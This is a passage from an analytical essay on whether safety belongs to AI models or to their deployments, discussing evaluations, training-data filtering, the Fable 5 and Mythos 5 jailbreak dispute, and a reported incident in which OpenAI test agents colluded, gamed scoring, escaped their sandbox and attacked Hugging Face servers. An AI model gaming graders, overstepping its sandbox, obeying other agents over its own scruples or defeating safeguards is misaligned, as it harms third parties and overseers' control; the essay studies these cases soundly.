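Even if all three premises are true, and "this model is safe" has no definite meaning without a stated context, it doesn't follow that a demand for proof is incoherent. The argument needs a further premise, that nobody may supply the context afterwards.

That premise is hard to believe. A regulator can name the uses, users and safeguards it is asking about. A developer can state the conditions under which it will offer the model, as a drug company does on a label. They may also rely on a shared understanding of which contexts count, as people usually do when they call something "safe".

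The formula from the previous section, P(H | M, C, T) ≤ t, is neither true nor false until somebody names a context for C or claims that the formula holds for every context on a list. Suppose a regulator lists three contexts and sets t at one in a million. A developer finds that the highest probability it can't rule out is 1 in 10 million in the first context, 1 in 2 million in the second and 1 in 200,000 in the third. The model meets the threshold in the first two contexts but not in the third, so the developer must add safeguards in the third or stop offering the model there.

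A critic might defend the missing premise by saying that the developer can't enforce the context it names. Drug makers can't enforce their labels either, but the comparison is less reassuring for AI. A finding that a model is safe for people who obey the terms of service doesn't help a regulator who fears that terrorists will use the model to make weapons. The context has to include people who break the rules and, for an open-weight model, people who remove the safeguards.

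A developer might also pick a context so narrow that almost any model would pass. This is a good reason to have someone else decide whether the stated context matches how people will really use the model.

A law might also demand proof too early, as the first version of SB 1047 arguably did by asking for a determination before training. A developer could describe its plans at that point, but it would know little about how the finished model would behave. All these objections are serious, but they show only that a particular demand can be badly designed, easy to evade or impossible to meet, not that it is incoherent.

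Safety engineers who think that safety belongs to whole systems still routinely ask for proof. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* describes safety as "a whole system property" that is inherently sensitive to context. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) starts from the same view but still calls for a systematic treatment of safety for every kind of AI, including general-purpose systems. In Leveson's method, engineers identify the hazards the whole system faces and then derive constraints that each component must satisfy. A manufacturer can't prove that its valve is safe in the abstract, but it can prove that the valve closes within two seconds at a stated pressure, which the plant's designer needs to know.

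### Where safeguards should go

In one of the earliest replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, agrees with many of their points but objects to the blanket claim in their title. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards belong in the system or the deployment context, and choosing the right place for each takes skill.

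O'Keefe's reply is about where to put safeguards, and it leaves open what "safe" means when applied to a model. A better lock on the front door makes a house safer, but that doesn't show that a door can be safe without a house. Someone could therefore agree with O'Keefe about safeguards and still think "safe model" is an incomplete description.

On the practical question, he differs from Narayanan and Kapoor only in degree. They think defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, but they also want developers to train models to refuse some requests. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, divides such controls into three layers: the training data, the model's weights or internal representations, and the filters on its inputs, outputs and actions. Each layer fails in its own way, so the paper recommends combining them.

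### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two products are a good test of the context argument because they have the same weights but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same as Mythos 5 | Same as Fable 5 |
| Users at launch | The general public | Vetted partners that defend critical software |
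| Requests about hacking | A filter passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 | The model answers them itself |
| Results on hacking tasks | Similar to Opus 4.8 | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development |
| Misaligned behaviour in tests | Presumed similar to Mythos 5 | Low, and similar to Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". The context in that claim is general use, and the claim covers the filters as well as the weights. In its technical report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic explained that it chose which of them to evaluate depending on the context. It used Mythos 5 to find out what the model could do and Fable 5 to find out what the public would get.

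Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. It could not make the same inference about hacking, because the filters made such a difference. Some facts that matter to safety therefore seem to hold wherever the same weights are used, while others depend on the system around the weights.

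In a passage about chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a clear warning about the model, even though it mentions no particular user or product. At least for attackers with money and expertise, it also casts doubt on the 2024 view that AI adds little because the information is already online.

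Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering work, and they took this as a sign that the whole approach was hopeless. Anthropic deliberately adopted a similar policy when it launched Fable 5. Filters passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and the company admitted that they would catch harmless requests. Across all subjects, the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic was willing to block a broad class of requests, although it did this mostly with separate software around the model.

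On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either product without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both products from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

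The company and the government then applied different standards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models. It said that the software flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and that other public models could find them too. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic thought that no developer could achieve perfect resistance, so it aimed to make successful attacks either narrow or very expensive and to detect them quickly. It argued that government withdrawals of models over narrow failures would essentially halt all new releases.

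Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a call with officials that a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad one. They were unmoved, according to Politico's account as summarised in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*.

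Anthropic and the government could both have been right by their own standards. Anthropic was asking how much risk Fable 5 added to that of models already on the market, when most of its users were ordinary customers. The government seems to have been asking whether a foreign intelligence service could misuse the models at all. Such a service has time, money and experts, and may need to succeed only once, so a model that adds little risk among ordinary customers can still fail the government's test.

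The government's judgment also changed while the product stayed the same. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is correct, officials reversed their decision within days because they had learned something new about how well the safeguards worked. This would fit Möller, Hansson and Peterson's view that safety depends partly on the state of our knowledge.

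The government let Mythos 5 return first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to organisations on a list attached to a letter, and to their foreign employees. His department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and he determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which had stronger filters but was for the general public, stayed offline until 1 July. This order makes sense if officials were judging each deployment, including its users. It is hard to explain if they were judging the weights, which were identical, or the filters, which were weaker on Mythos 5. The government had itself supplied a context for Mythos 5 by listing who could use it.

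Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also interfered more often with harmless programming. Anthropic reported no change to the model itself.

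Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and proposed a severity scale. One criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In a post explaining the scale, Anthropic imagined a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would count as severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, although the model's behaviour would be the same. So the context of a safety claim includes the other tools that attackers have. Under a standard based on comparison, though, each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer only has to show that its model is not much riskier than those already on the market, the total risk could rise a long way without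 any release failing the test.

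## Dispositions and capabilities that belong to the model itself

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the danger shrinks over time while the model stays the same. But some facts about a model that matter for safety stay fixed when its surroundings change. So even though harm depends on context, it doesn't follow that nothing about safety belongs to the model.

### Fragile glasses and door keys

Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning a property that consists in how a thing would respond in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Whether a wine glass breaks depends on whether someone drops it and how hard the floor is, but its fragility does not. A glass kept in a padded cabinet for forty years is fragile the whole time, while a steel pan in the same cabinet is not.

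The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "capacity" among the words people have used for dispositions. Friend and Kimpton-Nye treat dispositions as relatively uncontroversial properties and distinguish them from "powers", hypothetical properties that some philosophers introduce to explain why things behave as they do. So we don't need a theory of powers to say that a model could write a working exploit, just as we don't need one to say that a glass would break.

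A glass's fragility seems intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on the glass itself. A perfect duplicate would be fragile too, wherever it was. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, so a thing can gain or lose them without changing in itself. In one of her examples, a key can no longer open a front door after the owner replaces the lock, although the key hasn't changed. Another is weight, since a suitcase would press much less hard on a scale on the Moon.

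*Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park 2017) rejects McKitrick's definition, partly because of the intuition that an object would have its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. Park notes that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis also held that every disposition is intrinsic. Someone who holds this view can say that the key still has the power to open any lock with a certain arrangement of pins, and that the new lock isn't one of them. The two sides describe the key differently but agree about which doors it will open, so a safety inspector could work with either description.

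A developer can copy an AI model's weights exactly. The features that belong to the model itself are the ones that every copy shares. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 therefore had the same capabilities, although Fable 5's filters kept its customers from using some of them.

If "safe" works like "heavy", whether a model is safe depends on its surroundings, but the model itself is still either safe or not at a given time and place. This counts against the strongest version of the context argument, which holds that only applications can be safe. However, a developer that has tested only its model can't tell whether it is safe in a particular setting, because that depends partly on the setting.

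### The figures on a motor

Ng used the electric motor to argue that safety belongs to applications, but a motor also has properties of its own. Its nameplate lists a rated voltage, a speed and often a torque (turning force). These ratings are the same whether the motor is in a blender or a dialysis machine, and they limit what either machine can do.

A motor rated at 2 newton metres and 3,000 revolutions a minute produces about 630 watts. Gears can trade its speed for turning force, so a fifty-to-one gearbox would give 100 newton metres at 60 revolutions a minute. But gears can't add power. Lifting a one-tonne lift car at a metre a second takes about 9,800 watts, so the motor can't do it with any gearbox. With enough gearing, and ignoring friction, it could raise the car at about six centimetres a second.

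The engineer can therefore rule out a use without knowing which product the motor will end up in. Ruling out one use doesn't rule out every harm, since a motor far too weak for a lift may be strong enough to move the steering fins on a guided bomb. The rating also doesn't cover what the motor can do if somebody overdrives it for a few seconds, rewinds its coils or connects several motors to the same shaft.

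A dangerous capability can set a similar limit for a model. Suppose that a model can contribute to a harm H only by doing a task X, such as designing a working pathogen. Then, in any context C and over any period T,

P(H | M, C, T) ≤ P(M does X | C, T)

because the harm needs X and probably needs other things too, such as a laboratory and somebody willing to use the result. If the right-hand side is below the tolerable threshold t in every context that matters, the model is safe for H in all of them, and nobody has to know which one it will end up in.

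A model with a dangerous capability may cause no harm, because nobody asks it to use that capability or because a filter blocks the answer. The capability is therefore a hazard that belongs to the model, while the risk depends on how the model is used and what safeguards surround it.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover an AI system's capabilities only after training. Engineers, by contrast, choose a motor's torque in advance and can calculate it from the design. The paper gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim in a safety case. To test such a claim, people first have to agree on what it would mean for the model to be able to do X.

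### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the old idea that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. They develop it with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

An ability requires reliable success over many cases. One right answer proves little, since it may have been a guess. Harding and Sharadin make this point about models by imagining one that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It could in principle produce any text, including a correct mathematical proof, but nobody would conclude that it could do mathematics.

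One wrong answer doesn't prove much either, because Kevin may have been distracted or working in bad light. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. A model may fail a question because the wording is ambiguous or because the scoring software misreads its answer, so the paper treats a single failure as an observation, not yet a diagnosis. It defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items.

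Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. The distinction matters for language models because their performance can change with the wording of a prompt or the number of worked examples in it. One could therefore say that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions.

Harding and Sharadin think this is still too generous, because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's answer will be right, but the user won't have learned whether it can add. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules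 gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

Their definition therefore adds a condition about whether the model is trying. A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant test cases when it tries to. They say a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, without claiming that models have intentions.

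Evaluators can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. If it is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?".

Applying the definition also requires deciding where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and count prompts, tools and filters as background conditions. On this view, a capability can belong to the model even though the model's behaviour varies with its scaffold, because the definition requires only that the model succeed in some conditions, whether or not it is in them now.

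They admit that the boundary is largely a matter of convention. They think a model and an especially complex scaffold are better treated together as a new model.

They also consider an imaginary content filter that never fails. The model behind it would keep its general ability to produce harmful text but would lack that ability as deployed. Philosophers would say the filter masks the ability, as thick packaging masks the fragility of a vase.

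In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis describes a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would instantly cast a spell to stop it being fragile if anybody struck it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Lewis concluded that a simple conditional, "it would break if struck", can't define fragility. Fable 5 worked in a similar way, because its filter passed hacking requests to a weaker model as soon as they arrived. Somebody who tested only Fable 5 would have missed what its own weights could do. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers this case because it includes what the weights would do without the filter.

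Harding and Sharadin find it harder to classify training a model to refuse requests. They argue that this training makes the model attempt a task less often but mostly doesn't change its chance of success when it does. If no prompt could ever get the model to try, though, most people would say it had lost the ability, while Harding and Sharadin's definition might imply that it still had it. They suggest an amendment that counts only actions the model has some real probability of taking. Safety testers can probably leave this question open for now, since even Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

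### One model, several scores

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a capability doesn't depend on the scaffold, but evaluators can't measure one without using a scaffold. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test for AI made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported 62.7% with its standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. If a regulator had set a limit of 80%, the model would have been under it with the first scaffold and over it with the second.

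The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, since they all get the same scaffold. Harding and Sharadin would object that identical conditions may handicap one model more than another. They think a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. A custom scaffold may contain part of the solution, though, in which case whoever wrote it deserves some of the credit. Harding and Sharadin respond by counting only conditions in which the model is really trying to do the task and not, for example, repeating information from its prompt.

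The choice between scores is easier for a safety test. An attacker will use whatever works, so the higher score matters more, provided that attackers can get a scaffold like the one that produced it.

A model's measured capability can also depend on how its test runs are scored. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. A scorer has to decide, for instance, how to count a run in which the agent got the right result by exploiting a flaw in the test. That decision changes the agent's measured capability even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

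Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or extra training. A model that does well on a task after a lot of elicitation can do the task, but if it does badly, the evaluators may only have failed to find the right conditions. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, while establishing an inability requires ruling out every set.

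### From the strongest test to weaker contexts

Nobody can test a model in every possible set of conditions, so evaluators can try to cover many contexts with one hard test. They put together the strongest scaffold and elicitation they can manage and see whether the model can do X. If it can't, they infer that it couldn't do X with less help either. Written out, the inference is:

1. With the strongest scaffold and elicitation tried, the model almost never does X.
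2. No context on the list gives the model more help than it had in this test.
3. More help never makes the model worse at X.
4. Therefore the model almost never does X in any context on the list.

The inference is useful because it can cover a very long list of deployments. A regulator may not know whether a model will be used in a tutoring app, a hospital or a coding agent. If none of these gives the model more help than the evaluators did, one test covers all three. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also relied on an inability.

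A model that "almost never" succeeds at a task may still succeed for an attacker who can try many times. If the model fails in all 100 test runs, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 3%. If the rate were 3%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, and could tell a good result from a bad one, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Harding and Sharadin accept that the standard of reliability should depend on the capability, because even a single success may be worrying for some harmful capabilities.

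Extra scaffolding can also make a model perform worse. The model may waste time on a useless tool, or a long list of instructions may distract it. The scaffold that gets the best results from one model may not suit another. Evaluators can reduce this problem by trying several scaffolds and using the best result, instead of assuming that the most elaborate scaffold is the strongest.

The second premise is the hardest to defend because some of the contexts on the list may not exist yet, such as a better scaffold developed after the test. Someone who had tested GPT-6 Astra only with the standard scaffold would have underestimated its performance by 37 percentage points. Evaluators can leave a margin for future improvements, but the Astra result suggests that the margin would have to be large.

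Better scaffolds also reveal an ambiguity in Harding and Sharadin's definition, which mentions "some set of background conditions". These could be any possible conditions, or only those that people can create today. On the first reading, capabilities belong entirely to the weights, but no amount of testing could establish that a model lacks one. On the second, evaluators have a realistic chance of establishing this, but the model could gain the capability when somebody writes better software, much as a key could gain the power to open a door when somebody changes its lock. The second reading is more useful in practice, as long as everyone who claims that a model can't do something gives a date.

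A model that fails at X in an evaluation may still succeed after further training. Strictly speaking, Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a new model. But if very little training makes it succeed at X, they take this as indirect evidence that the original could already do X. They suggest that the amount of training needed might measure how hard a capability is to elicit. Evaluators can therefore retrain a copy on X. If the copy still fails, they can infer that users who retrain the model no more effectively than they did will also fail.

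This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can change the weights. Further training easily removes a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, developers can at best make such tampering laborious.

Finally, a model may get help from other models, such as by using a stronger one for a step it can't manage or dividing the work among many copies of itself. Evaluators can allow this in the test, but only with helpers that exist at the time. A model that relied on a 2026 helper might do better with one released in 2027, even though its own weights were unchanged.

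Harding and Sharadin distinguish between what a model can do and what a person can do with the model. An inexperienced programmer may be able to create malware by using a model that couldn't create it alone. The inequality above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the model itself has to do X. If the worry is that a model will help people make weapons, the test has to compare what people achieve with it to what similar people achieve without it.

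### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer may be able to make a model's inability last longer by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Position* distinguishes between suppressing a capability and removing it. A model still has a suppressed capability, and a determined user may be able to bring it out. On this account, refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, whereas filtering the training data may remove them.

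*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and processed 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on unfiltered data. For others, the researchers first removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The strict version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% of those in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second program, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, checked the suspicious documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed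 from that phase to about 5%. Running the second program took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that stands in for the knowledge needed to make weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they left out the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their results on unrelated subjects were not noticeably worse.

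O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the list of terms. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two powerful chips. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted the whole attack on most measures. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

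The filtered models' ignorance therefore seems to belong to their weights in a stronger sense than a refusal does. It remains when nobody runs a filter, and in some cases even after an attacker retrains the model.

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder for an attacker to get, since the WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also note that multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and that their own attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker might extract.

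A further experiment shows how easily context can supply the missing knowledge. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard to answer without the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the relevant text.

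O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract for the model can also read it without the model, so the model may not add much. This is reassuring when the model only repeats what is on the page, but less so when it is an agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that another group also greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering. But researchers who tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found it ineffective. The reason for the difference is hard to establish, partly because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, and that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics.

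They also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. *Position* argues that filtering is likely to be difficult because a filter has to catch nearly every relevant document, and a model may be able to work out the missing knowledge from harmless ones. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to do that, so the results of *Deep Ignorance* may not hold for the most capable models. Hacking is a particularly awkward case because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

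Filtering has done worse with toxic language. Researchers found that models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to attack, after safety training, than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. A model can insult somebody with ordinary words, without the particular facts it would need to help with a pathogen.

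## Harm a model causes when no user intends it

A model's propensity is how likely it is to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation, and knowing what the model can do isn't enough to determine it. Propensities matter most when the harm starts with the model's own behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, so its strongest support doesn't apply when no user intends harm.

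### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack. OpenAI was not running the tests for a customer, and most of the damage came from a research model it never meant to release.

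The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the filters and instructions used in its public products and let some agents reason for far longer than those products allow. It kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended each one to work alone.

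Some of the exercises were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

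Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check how an agent had obtained its flag. They then spent much of their effort trying to get round this check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring software didn't include the check.

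The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. A few declined to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and METR found that more than 90% of them joined in.

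### A disposition or a broken sandbox

One explanation is that OpenAI's isolation failed. The agents could reach Hugging Face only because flaws in the shared service gave them a way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings. An internal team noticed the messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI used software to monitor its agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

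This explains how the harm reached a real company and why it went on for days, but not why the agents attacked anyone.

The other explanation is that the model was disposed to behave this way. The best evidence comes from its training, weeks before the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. The behaviour wasn't confined to hacking exercises. As early as 12 May, an agent whose task needed a protein database had left a note asking others for the missing file.

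A difference in disposition would also explain why two models behaved differently in the same tests. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used the message board, and some attacked Hugging Face, but the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, led the attack. This comparison is rough because it depends on how many agents of each model were running and for how long.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. In preliminary experiments, adding the scaffold and instructions from its public products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100, with no change to the weights. If the model had a disposition to attack, it depended on circumstances that OpenAI's tests had supplied. The company described the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents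 coincided.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is harder to blame on failed isolation, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and found that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and lack of filters. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the unauthorised actions, pointed out that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they could and could not do on the internet. Unclear instructions may well have contributed, but AISI had asked the agents to attack simulated networks, not real people or organisations.

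Both explanations can be true, since the disposition accounts for the attempts and the weak isolation for their success. It is less clear how general the disposition was. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. METR thinks investigators should pursue such questions after an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

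### "No application, no safety question"

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a research model that was not in any product and had no customers. Within a week, the model had compromised another company. If only applications can be safe or unsafe, there was no safety question to ask about the model when the tests resumed.

A defender of the context argument can reply that the test was itself an application, and that its combination of scaffold, tools, instructions and sandbox was unsafe, rather than the model itself. That is a fair description of what happened. But if a laboratory test counts as an application, a model is in some application whenever anybody runs it. The claim that safety questions arise only within an application would then exclude only weights that nobody is using, and would give a developer no reason to put off those questions until it knows what its customers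 will build.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The rule applies even if OpenAI plans no product.

### What a propensity claim has to specify

In the notation used earlier for safety, a propensity is

P(M does B | S)

the probability that model M does B in situation S. This is easier to pin down than safety because it includes neither a harm nor a tolerable level of risk. Two people who disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree that a model goes outside its instructions in 5% of runs. Evaluators can also recreate S and run the test again.

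A claim about how often a model does some behavior B in a situation S must specify S. The model's rate of B in each possible situation is a property of the weights, and every copy shares it. But a single overall rate is an average over situations, so it depends on how often each situation comes up.

Suppose model A breaks its rules in 20% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of ordinary ones, while model B does so in 2% of impossible tasks and 1% of ordinary ones. If one task in a hundred is impossible, A breaks the rules about 0.3% of the time and B about 1%. If half of the tasks are impossible, the figures are about 10% for A and 1.5% for B. Which model is more prone to break rules therefore depends on the work the models will be doing.

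Evaluators also have to choose a description of B. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the Hugging Face attack: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. The same records fit all four, but they lead to different predictions. A tendency to please a grader might disappear in ordinary work, where there is no grader. A tendency to persist would probably show up there too, and a tendency to go along with other agents would matter only where other agents were present.

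Propensities are in one way harder to test than capabilities. Testers can estimate the most a model can do by using the strongest scaffold and elicitation, but there is no equivalent setup for finding its worst propensities. More reasoning time made OpenAI's agents more likely to join the message board, but it might make another model more careful. A test full of temptations may also look so artificial that the model behaves unusually well.

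### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to study a propensity is to describe a situation to a model and ask how it would act. In TrustLLM, a widely cited test, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model will do.

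The paper compares these tests with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly also behave like extraverts. Similarly, a model's answers must match its conduct once a scaffold lets it act, which the paper calls scaffold-generalization. The model's conduct must also carry over from one relevant real situation to another, which the paper calls situation-generalization.

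Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly attack scaffold-generalization. They imagine a model that works inside an AI company and is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would state this plainly, mention that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent would instead receive a jumble of messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's new version. It would have to work out that it was being replaced, and it could respond with any action its tools allowed instead of a yes or no. It would also act over many steps, with each result affecting the next.

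The paper presents its case as preliminary and the question as open, but the Hugging Face records offer the case some support. The agent that wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure gave the answer a questionnaire would mark as correct, but it took part after a message from another agent. A questionnaire that left out the other agent would have missed this.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

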